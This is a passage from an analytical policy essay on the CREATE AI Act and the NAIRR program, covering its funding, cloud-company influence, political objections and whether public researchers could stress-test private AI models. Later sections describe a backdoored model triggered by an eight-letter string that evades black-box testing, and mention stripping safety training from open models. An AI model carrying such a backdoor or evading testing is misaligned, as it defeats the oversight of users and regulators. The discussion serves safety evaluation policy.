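Björkman and Brewer write that the act would "permanently remove this addressable bottleneck". It can't do that without money, and neither text authorizes a specific amount. By early 2025, researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours from the pilot. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, meeting those requests would have cost about $200 million, almost seven times what Congress gave NAIRR for 2026. Some applicants surely asked for more than they needed, but even half the requests would have cost $100 million.

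The Computing Research Association has warned that NSF might have to cut other research to pay for NAIRR. That warning applies at least as strongly now as it did in 2025, because federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, as Kovac reported.

A small NAIRR would still be worth having. At the same price, a project of 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for the safety experiments described earlier, costs $20,000. A few hundred such projects could produce a great deal of safety research. Universities would still not equal the leading companies, but the case for the act doesn't depend on that.

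The better argument for a law is that it would let researchers plan further ahead. The op-ed says shared infrastructure would allow progress over longer periods, "free from the pressure of quarterly earnings". But research projects in the pilot last at most 12 months, so a team running a five-year study would have to win at least five allocations in a row. Neither text sets a longer term. NSF could offer multiyear allocations, and a legal duty to maintain NAIRR would make such promises more believable.

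### Whether cloud companies would benefit most

In the op-ed, Björkman and Brewer present benefits to "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest clouds, as a reason to pass the act. They expect public research to help these companies save energy and improve their chips. NAIRR's earliest critics saw benefits to these companies as a reason to oppose the program. The AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) argued that renting computing from the largest companies would entrench their power. Sarah Myers West of the same institute told Marketplace in 2024 that public money for NAIRR would ultimately flow to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and then to NVIDIA, which makes the chips.

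So far the amounts are tiny. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper critical of these companies, values the cloud market at $600 billion. If NSF spent all of NAIRR's $30 million on commercial clouds, it would increase that market by 0.005%. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) calculates that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025, over 1,600 times NAIRR's appropriation. Anyone who wants to reduce government support for these companies would achieve far more by changing the tax code.

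The companies' influence over research is a more serious concern. A student who learns to work on one company's cloud may keep using it after the free credits run out, and a university course built around that cloud is hard to move to another. West also pointed out that free access to models often came with "some strings attached", because companies decided which kinds of research to support. Anthropic's original offer to the pilot, for example, was for climate-related projects. A researcher who wanted to study whether Anthropic's model misleads its users would have needed another source of access.

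An opinion article in The Hill, some of whose writers had positions at Stanford HAI, proposed a compromise in which the government would buy researchers credits on existing clouds in the short term while it built a public cloud for the long term. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), another Vanderbilt paper, goes further and calls for publicly owned computing, data and models, as well as utility-style regulation of private AI companies.

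The concern about influence is a good reason to fund public machines, which neither 2026 text does, and to accept donations only on strict terms. It is a weaker reason to reject the act, because the pilot already depends on these companies even without the act.

### Whether the government should provide it at all

Semafor's *A plan to democratize access to powerful AI tools* reported in November 2024 that some conservative lawmakers were concerned about the cost of the first CREATE AI Act. It did not report that they blocked the bill, so this is only weak evidence of why it failed. The 2026 texts largely avoid this objection by authorizing no specific sum.

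David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns against government spending, criticized the first version in Townhall's *Schumer’s Misguided Plan to Hand AI Regulation to the Administrative State* (2024). In the column, McGarry did not object to the cost and accepted that NAIRR could help small developers, but feared that lobbyists or political factions would control its standards. As evidence, McGarry cited the task force's call to promote diversity, equity and inclusion throughout NAIRR, which might lead applicants to adjust their projects to suit officials.

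Neither 2026 text mentions diversity or equity, so that example is out of date. The broader worry still applies, because both texts let NSF decide which projects get priority, and each new administration could change those priorities. The House committee also removed the steering subcommittee and the independent assessment, which left fewer people outside NSF in a position to object.

McGarry also quoted Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, who feared that federally endorsed datasets would lead developers to train their models on the same narrow data. This seems unlikely, because NAIRR wouldn't require anyone to use its datasets, and researchers who now have little data would have more to choose from.

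Other critics object to a larger government role in AI without mentioning NAIRR. Writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, Nighohossian argues in *The government has no business in AI* that the government should not develop its own AI, just as it should not build "an operating system or a cellphone". NAIRR would mainly lend tools to researchers, which is closer to giving a research grant than to competing with OpenAI. The comparison also leaves out that the Defense Department paid for much of Berkeley's work on the Unix operating system in the 1980s, and that Apple's phones still use software descended from it.

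In a speech the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, mocked the idea that American AI now needed the government's help. He spoke at a committee meeting, apparently the one in July 2024 that approved the first CREATE AI Act, but he mainly attacked regulation and did not name the bill. The speech matters because Cruz became the committee's chair in January 2025, and S. 4441 needs either the committee's approval or its leaders' consent to bypass it. There is no public evidence that Cruz has held up S. 4441.

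A stronger free-market argument is that the government could give researchers cash and let them buy computing wherever they like. With $20,000, a professor could choose between 10,000 GPU-hours and several months of a student's pay. NAIRR offers only the computing, and some professors need the student more. However, steady computing work is much cheaper on public machines than on commercial clouds, and companies that donate computing might not donate cash instead. The sensible policy is probably to do both, by attaching computing time to NSF's ordinary research grants, as the task force suggested.

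Markets already supply GPUs well, but they supply little research that everyone can use but that can't be sold, such as a careful study showing that a popular safety method fails. The shortage of such research is the best reason for public funding, and it applies to some NAIRR projects much more than others.

### Foreign competition and the risk of a race

The op-ed's third premise relies on programs in Britain, the European Union and China, but only the British one closely resembles NAIRR. The United States is also strong in AI overall. Legis1 reports that nearly 60% of the world's most cited AI researchers work at American institutions, and that American AI companies attracted about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the global total. NAIRR's $30 million is too small to affect that lead much.

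A better version of the argument is that private money pays for what investors want, and other countries may get more public benefit from their AI research if they fund researchers to work on other things. But the pilot requires its users to publish their results, so Chinese scientists can read them as easily as American scientists can. The United States would gain mainly from the people NAIRR trained, if they stayed in the country.

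Some people worry more about speeding up the AI race than about losing it. FedScoop reported that the AI Now Institute and Data & Society wanted to pause rapid AI development until federal oversight was in place. Legis1 reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez more recently proposed halting AI data centers until the country has strong safeguards. Their proposal could affect NAIRR if it covered public research machines.

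NAIRR's users have far too little computing to build a model that rivals the leading ones, but they could still speed up the companies that do by finding better methods. Suppose an academic team uses small experiments to discover a way to train models with 1% less computing. If a leading model takes 1.25 billion H100-hours to train, as estimated earlier, the method would save its developer 12.5 million H100-hours. That is slightly more than the pilot's five university machines with H100-class chips could supply in a year. The op-ed lists this kind of improvement as a benefit, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would consider it a harm.

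How much this matters depends on what NAIRR's users study. Research on detecting backdoors mostly helps safety, while research on cheaper training mostly helps capabilities. The March 2025 House bill would have partly addressed the objection by reserving a share for safety work, but neither 2026 text keeps that provision.

Wider access could also help someone do harm, for example by removing the safety training from an openly released model. But a criminal would have little reason to use NAIRR for this. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning a large open model might cost $60 to $600 in GPU time, and a criminal could rent the chips without submitting a proposal for expert review and having NSF publish a summary of it.

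The greater risk is that an honest researcher publishes something dangerous. The Louisiana team's tests of whether attackers could corrupt AI coding assistants were useful, but attackers can learn from such work too. The U.S. Senate text would have NSF encourage users to release their software as open source, with no exception for tools that could cause harm. The House Science Committee's substitute would have NSF review NAIRR's own datasets and models for safety and security, but not what users make with them. A short review of the few projects that involve cyberattacks or dangerous biology would reduce this risk without much extra work, and NSF could require one under either text.

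### A bill that burdens no company

Björkman and Brewer are right that the act would put no new compliance duties on industry. They also write that it would not require Congress "to resolve contentious AI policy fights", and the 29–0 vote supports that claim. But they treat the House and Senate bills as a single proposal and call it "debated, refined". By July 1 the Senate committee had not debated S. 4441, and the two chambers had not agreed on whether NSF must create NAIRR.

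An uncontroversial bill can also have trouble getting attention. The Computing Research Association predicted in 2025 that the CREATE AI Act would need to be added to a broader legislative package to advance, which could draw it into disputes it has so far avoided.

Legis1 reports that progressive advocates and some Democrats wanted stronger, binding requirements on AI companies than the ten bills of June 25 contain. They did not oppose NAIRR. The lack of new duties on companies also limits what the act could do for independent testing.

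### Could public researchers stress-test private models?

The op-ed's most important premise for AI safety is that with public infrastructure, "private-sector models can be stress-tested" and risks "identified and addressed without a profit motive shaping the outcome". SIIA's *Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), a November coalition letter posted by the software trade group, similarly argued that the first CREATE AI Act would give researchers the computing power to analyze new models and understand their risks. In Sen. Todd Young's announcement, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network went further and linked the act to research on preventing a loss of control over AI.

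Computing is not the main obstacle for many tests. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, since the chance of never seeing it is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and output costs $15 per million tokens, roughly the price in the pilot's training materials, the answers cost $450. Checking them takes more money and time but doesn't require a supercomputer.

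A researcher who stress-tests a company's model needs the company's permission. Stress tests involve trying to get around a model's safeguards, which companies' terms of use often ban, and a researcher who tries without permission may lose the account or face legal threats. The model must also stay the same throughout the study. If a separate filter blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, the researcher may learn that the product is safe but learn nothing about the model behind it.

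Asking a model questions also cannot reveal everything about it. For example, someone could plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and trying them all would cost over $300 million at the same price, even with answers of only 100 tokens. A researcher with the model's weights could instead look for signs of the backdoor in its internal activity. This might also fail, but it could find the backdoor at a reasonable cost.

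The two 2026 texts provide little of this beyond the computing:

| What a tester needs | What the House and Senate texts provide |
|---|---|
| Computing | Access through NAIRR, with no guaranteed amount |
| Permission to question a private model | Only what the company offers |
| A version that stays the same during the study | No requirement |
| The weights of a private model | No requirement |
| Information about its training data | No requirement |
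| Legal protection for good-faith testing | None |
| The right to publish critical results | No specific protection |
| A response from the company to the findings | No requirement |

The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, announced that NAIRR would support "testing, benchmarking, and evaluation" and include a programming interface with "structured access to AI models". S. 4441 contains neither provision, though it does require NAIRR's resources to include models and testbeds. The announcement may have been based on an earlier version, since the March 2025 House bill did make testing one of NAIRR's purposes.

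Public funding alone would not remove the profit motive either. When a researcher uses a company's donated credits to test that company's model, the company has an interest in the result, and in the pilot it can also see the researcher's proposal.

Two of the other bills the House committee approved in June could help with parts of the problem. The bill on NIST's AI center covers measuring the risks of advanced systems. Under the voluntary reporting program in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, a university team that found a dangerous fault would have an official place to report it.

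Rep. Jay Obernolte has proposed requiring developers to give outsiders access, but in a different bill. According to his *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors and give them "sufficient access to company materials". They would also have to give the maintainers of certain critical open-source software access to their models for security work. University researchers would get no such right, though the draft would include NAIRR in a separate federal program for testing AI systems. The auditors would have a commercial interest of their own because the companies they audit would pay them, but the government could revoke an auditor's license for a serious failure of independence.

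The op-ed's fourth and fifth premises therefore conflict. A law that puts no duties on companies cannot make them open their models, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Under the CREATE AI Act, researchers could thoroughly test models whose weights anyone can download, but could test private models only as far as their owners allowed.

NSF could improve this without a change to either text by setting conditions on the gifts it accepts. It could require companies that contribute model credits to permit attempts to break the model's safeguards, keep one version available for the length of a project, let researchers publish without company approval, and leave the choice of who receives the credits to others. Some companies might give less on those terms, but NSF would learn which were willing to let independent researchers look for faults.
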